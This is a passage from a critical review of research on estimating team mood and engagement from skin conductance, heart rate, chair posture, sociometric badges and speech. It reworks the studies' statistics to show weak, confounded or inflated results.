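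Calculating synchrony begins with two recordings that share a clock and have the same number of readings per second. Liu and colleagues reduced each signal to one value a second and computed its slope over five seconds, to measure how fast it was rising or falling. They then correlated the two people's slopes within a 15-second window, moving the window forward one second at a time until the end of the task.

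To get a single score for the pair, they added up the positive correlations, divided by the sum of the negative ones without their minus signs, and took the natural logarithm. If the positive correlations add up to 600 and the negative ones to −400, the score is ln(600/400), or 0.41. A score of 0 means the signals moved together as much as they moved in opposite directions.

This method assumes that both people respond at the same speed. But a skin response can begin one to five seconds after the event that causes it, so two people who react to the same joke may have peaks several seconds apart. Dynamic time warping allows for this by stretching and compressing parts of one signal until it matches the other as closely as possible. The score is the distance that remains between the signals, and a smaller distance means more synchrony.

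Researchers have to limit how far they stretch the signals, because even unrelated signals can match well if stretched enough. Chikersal, Tomprou and colleagues allowed shifts of about five seconds in *Deep Structures of Collaboration*. Grassi and colleagues report a limit of one reading, or a quarter of a second on their wristbands. Both studies call the result synchrony, but their scores aren't comparable.

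The simplest team score, the average over all pairs, can hide large differences between pairs. If one of the six pairs in a team of four has a correlation of 0.9 and the other five have 0, the average is 0.15, the same as if every pair had a weak correlation of 0.15.

#### Testing against shuffled pairs

Unrelated signals can also appear to move together, especially if they change slowly. Researchers call this pseudosynchrony. They estimate it by combining people from different meetings into false teams, for example one member from each of four meetings, and calculating the same score for these teams. If 30 of 1,000 false teams score at least as high as the real one, chance alone would produce such a score about 3% of the time. *Group Synchrony for Emotion Recognition using Physiological Signals*, by Bota, Zhang and colleagues, cites work in which such shuffled data still had synchrony above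 zero, so a positive score is not enough to show real synchrony.

Passing this test shows that the members of a real team have something in common, but that need not be a feeling. Suppose each person's signal is the sum of a part that comes from the room, with variance V, and a part that comes from their own feelings, with variance W. If two people's feelings are unrelated to each other and to the room, only the first part makes their signals vary together, and the correlation between them is:

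correlation = V / (V + W)

With V = 2 and W = 3, the correlation is 0.4, although the two people's feelings have nothing in common. The room's part could be a slammed door, a bright slide or the heating coming on. Comparing real teams with false teams drawn from other meetings doesn't expose this, because the false teams' members weren't in the room when the door slammed. A stricter comparison would use people who watched the same presentation separately, and so had the same stimulus but no contact.

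The study by Liu and colleagues allows a rough version of this comparison, because students worked on a problem alone before discussing it. Pairs who collaborated a lot had an average skin-conductance synchrony score of 0.23 during the discussion. The other pairs had averaged 0.32 while everyone was still working alone. Apparently, working on the same task in the same classroom was enough to produce that much synchrony.

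### Predicting one person's feelings from the group

Bota and colleagues tested whether synchrony helps recognise emotion. Their method estimates one person's label from the labels of the others in the group, giving more weight to people whose signals resemble that person's. A label is either 1 (pleasant or aroused) or −1. If three colleagues have the labels 1, 1 and −1 and their synchrony with a fourth is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the weighted sum is 0.3, so the fourth person gets the label 1.

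Bota and colleagues used two existing sets of recordings. In the first, AMIGOS, 37 people watched four long videos, and three experts rated each person's arousal and valence every 20 seconds. Bota and colleagues used the recordings made in groups of four. The second set was K-EmoCon, the debates between pairs of students, which outside raters also labelled. They held out one person at a time for testing and compared the method with models that used only that person's own heart and skin signals. The table gives the best macro-F1 scores.

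| Recordings | Own signals only | Plain average of the others' labels | Weighted by synchrony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos, arousal | 0.594 | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| Videos, valence | 0.664 | 0.811 | 0.812 |
| Debates, arousal | 0.477 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| Debates, valence | 0.737 | 0.649 | 0.651 |

For the videos, using the group raised the scores by 13 to 15 percentage points, nearly all of which came from the other viewers' labels. Weighting those labels by synchrony added less than one point for arousal and almost nothing for valence. The labels were a good guide because everyone was watching the same video. In about 70% of the windows, the other members of the group all had the same label.

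Bota and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs those labels when it is in use. In a meeting of four, someone would have to rate three people before the system could estimate the fourth. The person in each test was new to the model, but the training data included people who had watched the same videos, often in the same group. The scores therefore don't show how well the method would work with a new team on a new occasion.

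#### Two surprising valence scores

The video scores were higher for valence than for arousal, which seems to contradict the physiology. In the models that used only a person's own signals, skin conductance didn't cause this difference, since its features scored about 0.51 for arousal and 0.52 for valence with a neural network. The better results came from heart rate variability, alone or with skin conductance. Bota and colleagues note that the experts' arousal and valence labels were strongly correlated (around 0.66). With labels this correlated, a signal that follows arousal will also predict valence. It would not do so reliably in a team whose lively moments include both jokes and arguments.

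The 0.737 for valence in the debates is weak evidence that sensing one person at a time works, because the model may have learned very little. About 92% of the windows had a pleasant label. Suppose half the participants had only pleasant labels and the model labelled every window pleasant. It would score 1 for each of those people and about 0.46 for each of the others, because it would miss all their unpleasant windows. The average would be 0.73 and the standard deviation 0.27, close to the 0.737 and 0.265 that Bota and colleagues report. They don't say how many participants had only pleasant labels, so this explanation is a guess.

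### Film audiences in Lisbon

G-REx, a later dataset by Bota and colleagues, is much larger and uses people's own reports. It contains more than 380 hours of recordings from 191 people at 31 film screenings at a university in Lisbon. The audience came for the film, agreed to wear the sensors when they arrived, and sat where they liked, often with friends.

After the film, a program picked out the moments when each person's skin conductance had risen most. Each person rewatched 20-second clips of these moments, usually five to ten of them, and rated their arousal and valence from 1 to 5. This took around ten minutes, far less than rating a whole film. After removing poor recordings, the researchers had 1,031 rated clips.

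Average heart rate and skin conductance did not differ significantly between clips that viewers rated differently for arousal (p = 0.22 for heart rate and 0.17 for skin conductance) or valence (p = 0.55 and 0.15). Both signals differed clearly between film genres, as did the ratings. So the averages reflected the film's genre better than what viewers said they had felt.

The signals may still contain information about feelings. The program chose only moments with a strong skin response, so calm moments were largely missing, and a relation is harder to find without one end of the range. Bota and colleagues also say that recognising emotion takes more than simple averages. They didn't train a model to do it, so the dataset has no accuracy score yet to compare with the others.

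Watching the videos in AMIGOS or the films in G-REx differs greatly from attending a work meeting. Audiences mostly sit still and quiet, and professionally made films are designed to make everyone feel the same thing at the same time. Colleagues talk, gesture and take turns, and departments can react differently to the same news, such as a budget cut. The debates in K-EmoCon are closer to a meeting, and there the group method's arousal score was only 0.526. But these were short debates between two students, with no manager present and no shared work to return to.

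### Satisfaction, tension and collaboration

Other researchers have related synchrony to how well people work together. Chikersal and colleagues studied about 60 pairs of strangers who sat in separate rooms and worked over a video link. Each pair spent about half an hour on six short tasks, such as solving puzzles, remembering details and coming up with ideas. The researchers used the pair's average score as a measure of its "collective intelligence". Wristbands recorded each person's pulse and skin conductance, and software identified positive and negative expressions in the video. After the tasks, the members rated their satisfaction with the team.

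Pairs with more synchrony in skin conductance tended to be more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.33, which accounts for about 11% of the variance in satisfaction. Collective intelligence had almost no correlation with skin-conductance synchrony (−0.06) but did correlate with synchrony in facial expressions (0.30). Heart-rate synchrony was not significantly related to either outcome.

The satisfaction result is fragile because its p-value was 0.04 and it was one of six correlations between a type of synchrony and an outcome. If none of the six relationships were real and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value of 0.04 or lower about 22% of the time. Satisfaction averaged 4.12 out of 5 and varied little, so the study included few unhappy teams. Pairs with more heart-rate synchrony also tended to have less skin-conductance synchrony (−0.32), which is odd if both measure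 shared arousal.

Synchrony can also accompany bad feelings. Chikersal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Mønster and colleagues in which skin-conductance synchrony was associated with negative feelings and tension in the group. A program would need other evidence to decide whether a team with a high synchrony score is content or tense.

Chikersal and colleagues suggest that an intelligent meeting room could raise the temperature or the background noise near a person whose arousal was out of step with the team's, until that person was in sync. They note that nobody knows whether this would make the team more satisfied. Warming someone until they sweat like their colleagues would change the synchrony score through the direct effect of heat, as a faulty radiator could.

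In a classroom study, Liu and colleagues found a clearer difference, though for collaboration rather than mood. They studied 15 students in small discussion groups during ordinary sessions of a university course. Two raters watched videos of the sessions and sorted pairs of students by how much time each pair spent in close conversation, making eye contact or attending to the same thing. The more collaborative pairs had an average skin conductance synchrony score of 0.23, compared with −0.17 for the rest. A randomly chosen pair from the more collaborative category would have a higher score than a randomly chosen pair from the other category about 77% of the time.

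Heart-rate synchrony did no better than guessing, at 45%. Liu and colleagues think taking turns talking may explain this, since one person's heart speeds up while the other's slows down. The skin-conductance result comes from fewer than 30 pairings, many of which shared a member or repeated the same two people a week later, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairings suggests.

### Wristbands in real meetings

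Grassi and colleagues had 30 employees at three Swedish companies wear wristbands through the working day for one or two weeks. They collected 226 records of people taking part in meetings, 70 of them remotely. After each meeting, participants rated how energetic they had felt, how quickly the time had passed and how meaningful the meeting had been. The researchers used these ratings to measure one kind of engagement and the ratio of arousing intervals to measure another, which they call emotional engagement.

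Self-reported engagement and the skin-conductance ratio varied with different features of the same meetings. Speakers and people who joined in the discussion reported more engagement than listeners, and people reported less in meetings of five or more and late in the afternoon. The skin-conductance ratio had no significant relation to role, meeting size or time of day. It was lower in meetings of more than an hour, where the self-reports didn't fall significantly. These differences may partly reflect small numbers, but a company that shortened its meetings because of the wristband data would be acting on a change its employees had not reported.

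Grassi and colleagues also calculated synchrony for 46 pairs who attended the same meetings. Synchrony did not differ significantly between pairs in the same room and pairs with at least one remote member, but only ten pairs had a remote member. Meeting length and whether the pair shared a room together explained just 6% of the variation in synchrony. The researchers say they don't recommend such sensors for monitoring employees.

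Zeyda, Stracke and colleagues (2024), in *Your body tells more than words*, tried to predict how productive people thought a meeting had been. Smartwatches recorded the heart rate, arm movements and speech intensity of 16 team members in 26 meetings, and participants rated productivity at the end. A random forest predicted the ratings correctly in roughly 60% of cases, but this accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how common each rating was. Zeyda and colleagues report only one significant predictor, how much arm acceleration varied, so the watch's most useful sensor may have been its motion sensor. Perceived productivity also differs from mood, since people can get a lot done in a tense meeting.

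Bota and colleagues describe MOSAIC, a US government programme in which several research teams tried to detect positive and negative feelings, stress and anxiety during people's normal working routines. No team met the programme's targets, and accuracy was near zero. One possible reason is that participants reported their feelings only once a day, while heart rate changes from minute to minute. More timely reports may not be enough, though. In the smartwatch study by Kunc and colleagues, participants reported their feelings within minutes, but the models still failed on people whose data they had not been trained on.

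## Posture, movement and face-to-face contact

Movement is easier to record than pulse or sweat, because the sensor doesn't have to touch the skin. The smartwatch study by Zeyda and colleagues suggested that movement may also be more informative. Researchers have put movement sensors into chairs, and into badges that also record who faces whom and who is speaking.

### Fourteen teams on sensing chairs

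An earlier sensing chair had more than 4,000 pressure sensors in its seat and back. Wu and colleagues built one with only four, which makes it cheap enough to equip a whole meeting room. The chair can detect that someone is leaning forward, but not whether they are doing so to listen, take notes or reach for coffee.

The 46 participants belonged to 14 existing university teams of three to five people. Their meetings, including regular team meetings and workshops, lasted 26 to 49 minutes. The researchers told people to behave as usual, including using their phones or stepping out. A camera above the screen and microphones on the table recorded the meetings. The chairs capture no faces or voices, but the study needed the video for its labels.

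After the meeting, participants watched the recording and drew a line showing how engaged they had been, from −1 (not at all) to 1 (very). They also marked at least ten moments when their mood had changed, first for themselves and then, after a discussion, for the group.

### Movement and arousal

The main measure was posture activity, meaning how much a person's centre of weight moves. The table shows its rank correlations with what people reported.

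| Posture activity of | Engagement | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Groups | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

The correlations with engagement and arousal are statistically significant, but those with valence are not. The correlation of 0.37 means that a group's movement accounts for about 14% of the variation in the ranks of its arousal. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, a program that picked the livelier of two moments from these meetings by choosing the one with more movement would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same method would pick the more pleasant moment about 53% of the time.

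The correlations are higher for groups than for individuals, perhaps because averaging reduces the effect of one person's fidgeting. In this study, the centre of a person's weight was only weakly correlated with their valence (all correlations were below 0.1), although earlier research has linked slouching to low mood.

People moved more when they were cheerful, excited or irritated, and less when they were calm, relaxed or bored. This makes a cheerful team hard to distinguish from an irritated one, as with heart rate, although irritated people moved more irregularly. Tension is also an activated state, but groups moved less when they were tense than when they were cheerful or excited, apparently because people stiffened. A display that treated increased movement as a sign of tension would therefore mistake amusement for tension and miss much of the actual tension.

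### A score for sitting alike

Wu and colleagues also calculated postural synchrony, which measures how similarly the members of a group are sitting:

PS = 1 / (1 + variance of left–right position + variance of front–back position)

Each position is the centre of a person's weight on their own chair, from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other. The variances measure how much the members differ at that moment, and the program averages the score over each minute. Here are some examples for a team of four, with the variance calculated by dividing by four:

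| What the four people do | Left–right variance | Front–back variance | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit still in the centre of their chairs, absorbed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sit still in the centre of their chairs, bored | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One leans forward by 0.6 to present, three sit still | 0 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| Two on each side of a table lean 0.3 towards a speaker at its head | 0.09 | 0 | 0.92 |

A team gets the highest possible score if its members sit still in the same position, whether they are absorbed or bored. The team in the last row gets the lowest score of the four, although everyone is attending to the same person. To do so, people on opposite sides of the table have to lean in opposite directions relative to their chairs, and the formula doesn't account for where the chairs are.

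The formula also does not account for timing. If all four people shift forward by the same amount at the same time, the differences between their positions stay the same, and so does the score. Postural synchrony therefore measures how similar people's positions are, whereas the synchrony scores for skin conductance compare how signals change over time.

The score was still significantly higher when a team reported a shared mood than when it didn't. This difference appeared at low and medium levels of engagement but not at high ones. In the videos, highly engaged teams were often brainstorming. They laughed, nodded and looked at each other, but each person moved in their own way.

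The videos also show that a high score can come from very different situations. Members of one team sat still and leaned forward while waiting for others to come up with ideas, and they reported a calm mood. In other teams, people leaned in together and laughed at a colleague's story. One team had high synchrony but reported a neutral mood and little engagement.

Synchrony often rose only after the mood had changed. In one example, a team went from calm to excited when someone told a story. One person laughed and leaned to the side, and the others adopted similar postures over the following minute. The method may cause part of this delay, because a one-minute average takes a minute to reflect a change fully. People who watch a recording also know what is coming, and may mark the new mood at the remark that caused it instead of at the moment they felt it.

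Facilitators and people who talked a lot matched the rest of the group's posture less, while listeners sat more like each other. A system that ignored these roles could mistake good leadership for a rift in the team, or polite listening for a shared mood.

### How firm the chair results are

The labels are much less frequent than the sensor data. A team that marks ten moments in a 40-minute meeting provides one label every four minutes on average, and the researchers filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between labels. If a team marked "cheerful" (valence 1) at minute 10 and "neutral" (valence 0) at minute 14, its estimated valence at minute 12 would be 0.5, even if the good mood had ended abruptly at minute 11.

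Participants also saw themselves move in the video, so they may have rated a moment as lively because they were leaning in and gesturing. Their ratings would then partly reflect the same movement that the chair measured.

The researchers counted neutral moods as not shared, which complicates the synchrony result. The "not shared" category therefore includes teams whose members agreed that their mood was neutral, along with any teams whose members felt differently from one another. A display would need to distinguish the two, since only the second might need a manager's attention.

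The p-values are probably too small, because standard tests treat the study's overlapping windows as independent. Wu and colleagues don't give the number of data points behind each correlation. At the group level, a correlation of 0.19 was significant and one of 0.14 was not, which would fit between 110 and 195 points. Ten marked moments from each of 14 groups would give 140. The reporting also seems to contain errors. The results table gives a less strict significance level for the 0.37 correlation than the text does. Among the individual correlations, it marks 0.15 as more significant than 0.19, which shouldn't happen if both come from the same number of observations.

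Even 140 data points come from only 14 groups, whose members influence each other. Suppose workshop teams move more and report more energy than teams in planning meetings. Movement and arousal would then correlate across all the data, even if they were unrelated within each meeting. The most cautious analysis would count each team once, and a rank correlation across 14 teams would then have to reach about 0.54 to be significant at the 5% level.

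The study did not test a model on new teams, so it gives no accuracy figure for a sensing chair. Only the first author coded the videos, and the findings about delays and speakers come from selected examples.

Wu and colleagues describe posture signals from the chairs as "probabilistic indicators" whose meaning depends on the situation and on a group's habits. More movement can mean livelier discussion, but it can also mean fatigue, discomfort or that someone is doing something else. In some groups people show a good mood by laughing and shifting about, and in others by sitting quietly and paying attention. The researchers suggest combining the chair data with information about the task, such as whether anyone is using the whiteboard or the shared screen. They also warn against using synchrony to detect changes of mood immediately, and think it is better suited to showing that a shared mood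 has settled.

### Badges that record contact

Sensors in chairs collect data only while people are sitting in them. In the 2000s, researchers at the MIT Media Lab developed the sociometric badge to record face-to-face contact throughout the working day. Several of them founded Sociometric Solutions in 2010, which sold the badges and renamed itself Humanyze in 2015.

The badge hangs around the neck and is about the size of a deck of cards. An accelerometer records movement, and a microphone records features of the voice, such as loudness, without storing the words. Bluetooth detects other badges nearby. An infrared sensor detects another badge in front of it, within one to two metres and about 15 degrees to either side. It is meant to register two people standing and talking face to face, but can miss two who talk while sitting side by side.

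*TeamSense* (Zhang, Olenick and colleagues, 2018) reviews some of the early studies. One followed 22 employees of a German bank for a month and found that simple summaries of the badge data accounted for only a tenth of the variation in what people reported. Research with nurses and bank employees found that more face-to-face contact went with lower job satisfaction, so it would have been wrong to take frequent conversation as a sign of a happy team there.

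#### Four months in a simulated Mars habitat

Zhang and colleagues studied a team of six volunteers who spent four months in a habitat about six metres across. The stay simulated a mission to Mars, with a 20-minute delay on messages to the outside. One volunteer left early, and the other five wore badges on 54 to 107 days each, which gave 451 person-days of data.

The crew were supposed to fill in a short survey every morning and evening, though most of the answers came in the evening. They used nine-point scales to rate how tense or relaxed, sluggish or active, and sad or happy they felt. They also rated the team's task cohesion (whether members were committed to their work) and social cohesion (whether members were maintaining their relationships).

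The researchers used the badge data to calculate how often people faced each other, how much they moved and spoke, and how closely two people's movements and voices matched while they were in contact. They trained models to identify days when a person's rating was below 5 and days when the team's cohesion was below its average for the mission. The table shows the models' accuracy with all types of badge data combined.

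| What the model had to identify | Model | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| A tense day for one person | 84.1% | 82.8% |
| A sluggish day for one person | 73.2% | 70.6% |
| A sad day for one person | 71.9% | 69.1% |
| A day of low task cohesion for the team | 74.7% | 59.5% |
| A day of low social cohesion for the team | 64.1% | 51.7% |

The models barely detected how individuals felt. Their AUC for the three feelings was between 0.52 and 0.58, whichever badge data the researchers used. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad day as worse than a randomly chosen other day, so guessing gives 0.5. Even these results came from favourable conditions, because each model had trained on other days from the same person.

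The result for task cohesion was much better, with an AUC of 0.80. It rose to 0.84 when the researchers left out the fifth of the days closest to the average, which makes prediction easier, just as dropping segments that raters disagree about does. The badge data predicted task cohesion better than the crew's own ratings of their feelings did (0.71). But cohesion is different from mood, since a team can be committed to its work and still be tired and irritable.

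The evidence for cohesion is also weaker than four months of recording suggests. The percentages are consistent with 59 correct answers out of 79 days, compared with 47 for always giving the most common answer, although the researchers report having 95 days of data. The model had 85 features available, more than the apparent number of days. For each day tested, it was trained on all the other days of the same mission, including the day before and the day after, when conditions in the habitat were probably similar. It was not tested on a second team.

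The most important feature for task cohesion was the lowest amount of contact any member had that day. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a withdrawn member could be a warning sign. However, they ranked the features by size of effect, regardless of direction, and crew members tended to rate task cohesion slightly lower on days when they had more contact. More contact may sometimes lead to more friction in a habitat six metres across.

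Unlike in the chair study, people whose badges recorded more movement over the day felt more sluggish, with a correlation of −0.46. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since the badge study averaged whole days of physical work and leisure, while the chair study used minutes of sitting. The badge study also combined the data of all five people, so the result may partly show that the most active crew members generally felt more tired. Still, a rule such as "more movement means more energy" can't be applied to a new setting without testing it there.

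#### Faults in the badges

Some of the badges' measurements were unreliable. In *The Promise and Perils of Wearable Sensors in Organizational Research*, Chaffin, Heidl and colleagues (2015) mounted 24 badges on two boards and moved the boards apart. Bluetooth should work up to about ten metres, but some badges still detected each other at 40 metres, much too far for a conversation. Ignoring weak signals reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

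Some badges were also consistently more sensitive than others, and this error does not cancel out over weeks of recording as random errors largely do. An employee with a sensitive badge would appear to be at the centre of the team's contacts every day, and collecting more data would make the false result look more certain.

In *How honest are the signals?*, Kayhan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested ten badges for use in meetings. They synchronised the clocks as the manual instructed, then played a tone to all the badges at once. The recorded times differed by up to 35 seconds. In another test, two laptops played a scripted conversation in which each speaker took six turns. The company's software counted 54 turns for one speaker and 67 for the other. If one badge records a sentence several seconds later than the other, the software can treat it as a new turn or an interruption.

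The software also calculated "mirroring", or how similarly two people moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers taped the badges together and attached them to a vibrating massage chair, then had someone wear them on a treadmill. The badges made the same movements, so their scores should have been close to 1, but the average was 0.10. A study could therefore have learned little from this score about whether colleagues were in tune with each other.

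The underlying data were much better. The raw movement signals of the taped badges had correlations of at least 0.92, and their data could be used to distinguish standing still from moderate and vigorous movement. Kayhan and colleagues therefore recommend playing a tone at the start of each recording to align the data afterwards, and calculating similarity from the raw signals. Zhang and colleagues calculated their own similarity measure for the Mars crew, but they compared people minute by minute and don't describe correcting the clocks. An error of 35 seconds would be more than half of each one-minute interval.

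### From badges to a happiness score

*Exploring Relationship between Face-to-Face Interaction and Team Performance Using Wearable Sensor Badges* (Watanabe, Ishibashi and Yano, 2014) used a similar badge, developed by the Japanese company Hitachi, to follow staff at two insurance call centres. The centres tended to handle more calls per hour on days when contact between employees was closer, although the measures of contact that mattered differed between the two. Individual employees' contacts and movement were not significantly related to their own performance. Employees were physically active in 38% of minutes when they were facing someone and 26% when they were not, so movement sensors partly pick up conversation.

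The researchers then asked supervisors at one centre to talk more to operators who had little contact with others. Over two weeks, calls per hour there rose 11%, from 2.73 to 3.03, while the other centre stayed at about 2.2. The operators knew only that the measurements would continue. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that the extra attention may have changed how people worked. With only one centre in each condition, any other local change could also explain the difference, and nobody measured whether the operators felt better.

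Hitachi later claimed it could measure happiness. Yano, Akitomi and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Happiness Using Wearable Technology*, recorded the movements of 468 employees and measured how long each stretch of activity lasted. In groups that fit their "1/T rule", the chance of stopping is inversely proportional to the time someone has already been active, so a person who has been moving for ten minutes is half as likely to stop in the next moment as one who has been moving for five. The better a department fit this rule, the happier its employees were according to a questionnaire designed to measure depression, with a correlation of 0.92.

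This is far higher than any correlation in the chair study, but it is based on the averages of only ten departments. Averaging over dozens of people hides most of the differences between them, so it doesn't show how well the badge can assess one employee or a team of four. It also doesn't show that the score would follow changes in one department's mood from week to week. Yano and colleagues put the probability of getting such a result by chance at less than one in a million. A standard test on ten independent averages gives about one in 6,000, which is still strong evidence of a relation across departments.

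Hitachi (2015) announced a commercial badge that measured an "organization activation level", which it said was strongly correlated with productivity. Hitachi (2017) reported that more than 20 companies had used the service by October 2017 and that it was developing a version for the motion sensors in smartphones. Humanyze has stopped selling its badge, and its software now relies mainly on records that employers already have, such as entry-card times and data about emails, calls and online meetings.

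## Voices, faces and words

Meeting software already records what people say, how they say it and, if the cameras are on, their facial expressions. An employer can therefore try to estimate mood without buying chairs or badges fitted with sensors. These signals also provide information about valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is), which pulse and movement mostly do not.

### From a voice to a rating

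People who become agitated tend to speak louder, faster and at a higher pitch, so the voice follows arousal much as the pulse does. Older programs directly measured the average pitch over a few seconds, how much it varied, the loudness and the speaking rate, and a model learned how much weight to give each. An angry colleague and a delighted one can have similar values on all of these measures.

Newer programs learn their own features from a picture of the sound. In *Classifying the emotional speech content of participants in group meetings*, Morgan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) cut recordings into eight-second clips of 128,000 measurements each. For each clip, they calculated the energy in 128 frequency bands at 251 points in time. This produces a kind of image in which a louder voice is brighter and a rising pitch slopes upwards. A network of the kind used to recognise objects in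 photographs detects small patterns in the image, and another component tracks their sequence. The program then rates the speech for arousal, valence and dominance (how much control the speaker seems to have).

Most researchers now start from a large speech model that has already learned from huge numbers of recordings. Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, used two of these, WavLM and Whisper. The speech model turns a clip into a long list of numbers, a text model can do the same for the transcript, and small networks convert the combined list into ratings. Each network produces a number x between 0 and 1, which the program stretches to the 1-to-7 scale that the raters used:

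rating = 1 + 6x

An output of 0.75 becomes a rating of 5.5. In the validation data, adding the transcript raised the concordance correlation for valence from 0.700 to 0.733 and for arousal from 0.653 to 0.669. Valence probably gained more because words often show whether news is good when the tone of voice doesn't.

### What a meeting room does to the voice

Most results on speech come from microphones close to the speaker's mouth. The direct sound of a voice weakens by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so moving the microphone from a lapel 20 centimetres away to the middle of a table 1.6 metres away weakens it by about 18 decibels, while the ventilation noise stays the same. Someone who leans back from a table microphone also sounds quieter in the recording, which a program could misclassify as calm.

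Morgan and colleagues had 16 microphones on the ceiling of their meeting room, but used only the recordings from lapel microphones. These picked up so little of the other participants that raters could judge two people separately even when they talked at once. A single room microphone mixes everyone's voices together. For *Incorporating Interpersonal Synchronization Features for Automatic Emotion Recognition*, Quan, Miyake and Nozawa (2021) had one audio file for each pair of speakers and split it by speaker manually, which nobody could do during a live meeting.

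Silent members are a more basic problem because they provide no voice data. Suppose a manager talks for 24 minutes of a 40-minute meeting and three colleagues talk for eight, six and two minutes. The manager is cheerful (valence 1) and the others are irritated (valence −1). Even if the program rates every sentence correctly, the average weighted by speaking time is 0.2, or slightly pleasant, because the manager did 60% of the talking. Counting each person once gives −0.5, but the quietest colleague's rating then depends on two minutes of speech, and anyone too angry to speak is still left out.

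### Fourteen meetings about the moon

Morgan and colleagues tested voice analysis on real group discussions, although the participants were mostly students who hadn't met before. In 14 meetings, 45 people in groups of three or four had 15 minutes to agree on a ranking of 15 items for survival on the moon. Two raters listened to each stretch of speech, in random order, labeled it with an emotion and gave it ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers kept only the stretches on which both raters agreed, about 4,500 of them.

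Raters labeled 78% of the clips as neutral, 12.5% as happy, 4% as frustrated, 3.5% as excited and 2% as sad. Anger was so rare that the researchers left it out. Recordings of polite strangers working together give a model few examples of how a tense team sounds.

Morgan and colleagues' best model reached a concordance correlation of 0.42 for arousal but only 0.20 for valence. Prabhu and colleagues reached 0.51 for valence in their video discussions, with a model that also used facial data. The results are only loosely comparable because Prabhu and colleagues rated whole groups, while Morgan and colleagues rated individual speakers.

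When the model had to choose one of the five emotions, it was right 34.2% of the time, or 32.6% on a score that appears to count every emotion equally. Always answering "neutral" would get about 78% on the first measure and 20% on the second. So the model had learned something about the rarer emotions, but it also labelled many neutral clips as emotional. Morgan and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test speakers out of the training data, so the scores for a new team could be lower. They conclude that such methods can't yet extract emotion reliably from natural speech without human help.

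The same study reports two much higher figures. From the emotions in people's speech, the researchers identified the person whom the group saw as its leader in 71% of the meetings (10 of 14) and the main contributor in 86% (12 of 14). These calculations used the raters' labels, not the model's output, so they do not measure automatic emotion recognition. The researchers also appear to have fitted their formula to the same 14 meetings they used to check it. The figures suggest a link between how people sound and how much influence others think they have, but the direction of the link is uncertain. Sad-sounding speakers were less likely to be seen as leaders, and Morgan and colleagues point out that people may sound sad because the group keeps overruling them.

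Groups can also have several feelings in one meeting. *Self-assessed Emotion Classification from Acoustic and Physiological Features within Small-group Conversation* (Chien, Chou and Lee, 2021) used recordings of three-person groups, mostly students in Taiwan, who had 30 minutes to plan a shopping task. Afterwards, participants rated how strongly they agreed that each emotion on a list had been present. Of the 192 people with usable audio, 147 reported nervousness, 127 happiness, 125 annoyance and 118 excitement. Nine in ten reported at least two of the eight emotions analysed. A program that assigns one emotion to such a meeting will leave out most of what its members reported. A program that always includes "nervous" will be right about that emotion for 77% of them.

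### Natural speech from podcasts

The largest tests of emotion recognition in natural speech use podcasts. According to *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026), the current version of the MSP-Podcast collection has 267,905 clips from 3,641 speakers, and at least five people rated each clip. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* describes a competition at Interspeech, a speech technology conference, that used an earlier version of the collection. The competition attracted 93 research teams and tested their models on new speakers.

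One competition task was to sort 3,200 clips into eight emotions, 400 for each. Random guessing would have a macro-F1 of about 0.125, and the organisers' own system scored 0.329. Dutta, Balaji and colleagues (2025) combined five models by majority vote in *ABHINAYA* and came fourth of 166 entries with 0.418. After the deadline, they finished training one of the models, which raised the score to 0.440, higher than the best published result.

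The other task was to estimate ratings. Lertpetchpun and colleagues won with a concordance correlation of 0.683 for arousal and 0.642 for valence. *Lessons Learnt* describes the system with the best valence score, 0.695. These scores are much better than Morgan and colleagues' results for meetings, and the gap between arousal and valence has nearly closed. This is probably partly because the new systems use words as well as tone.

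The competition's test, like Hung and Gatica-Perez's cohesion study, left out clips on which raters couldn't agree. Such clips made up 19% of the training data. In the current version of the collection, *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* finds high disagreement in 26% of the clips in one test set and 34% in another. The threshold is 0.6 on a scale where 0 means that everyone chose the same emotion. If 1 means an even spread over all nine categories, five raters who chose four different emotions between them would score 0.61.

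The scores are also hard to apply to other settings because the test has the same number of clips for each emotion. Suppose a program detects half of all frustrated clips and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If one clip in eight is frustrated, as in a balanced test with eight emotions, 42% of the program's alerts are correct. If only 4% of clips are frustrated, as in the moon meetings, 17% of its alerts are correct.

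Scores also drop from development to the final test. One of the models that Lertpetchpun and colleagues submitted scored 0.733 for valence on the validation data and 0.619 in the competition. They had used the validation data to choose the best version of each model, which tends to favour versions that happen to suit those clips.

### EmoNet's high scores

Some published figures for conversations are far higher. *EmoNet* (Alhussein, Alkhodari and colleagues, 2024) reports 87.82% accuracy for arousal and 83.79% for valence. Its model estimates the "emotion climate" between two people from speech, heart rate, electrodermal activity and "affect dynamics" (how feelings change over time). The data come from the K-EmoCon debates between pairs of students.

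Both figures are plain accuracies for a choice between low and high. The abstract doesn't report how common each class was, or whether the same people appeared in the training and test data. Uneven classes or shared participants could account for much of the result.

The share of the most common class depends on whether neutral ratings, by far the most frequent in these debates, count as low or high. Suppose 60% of the windows have the middle rating of 3, 25% a higher one and 15% a lower one. A program that always answers "low" is right 75% of the time if neutral counts as low, while one that always answers "high" is right 85% of the time if neutral counts as high, which would beat EmoNet's valence score. In the version of the outside raters' labels that Bota and colleagues used, about 92% of the windows were pleasant, so always answering "pleasant" would beat EmoNet by eight percentage points.

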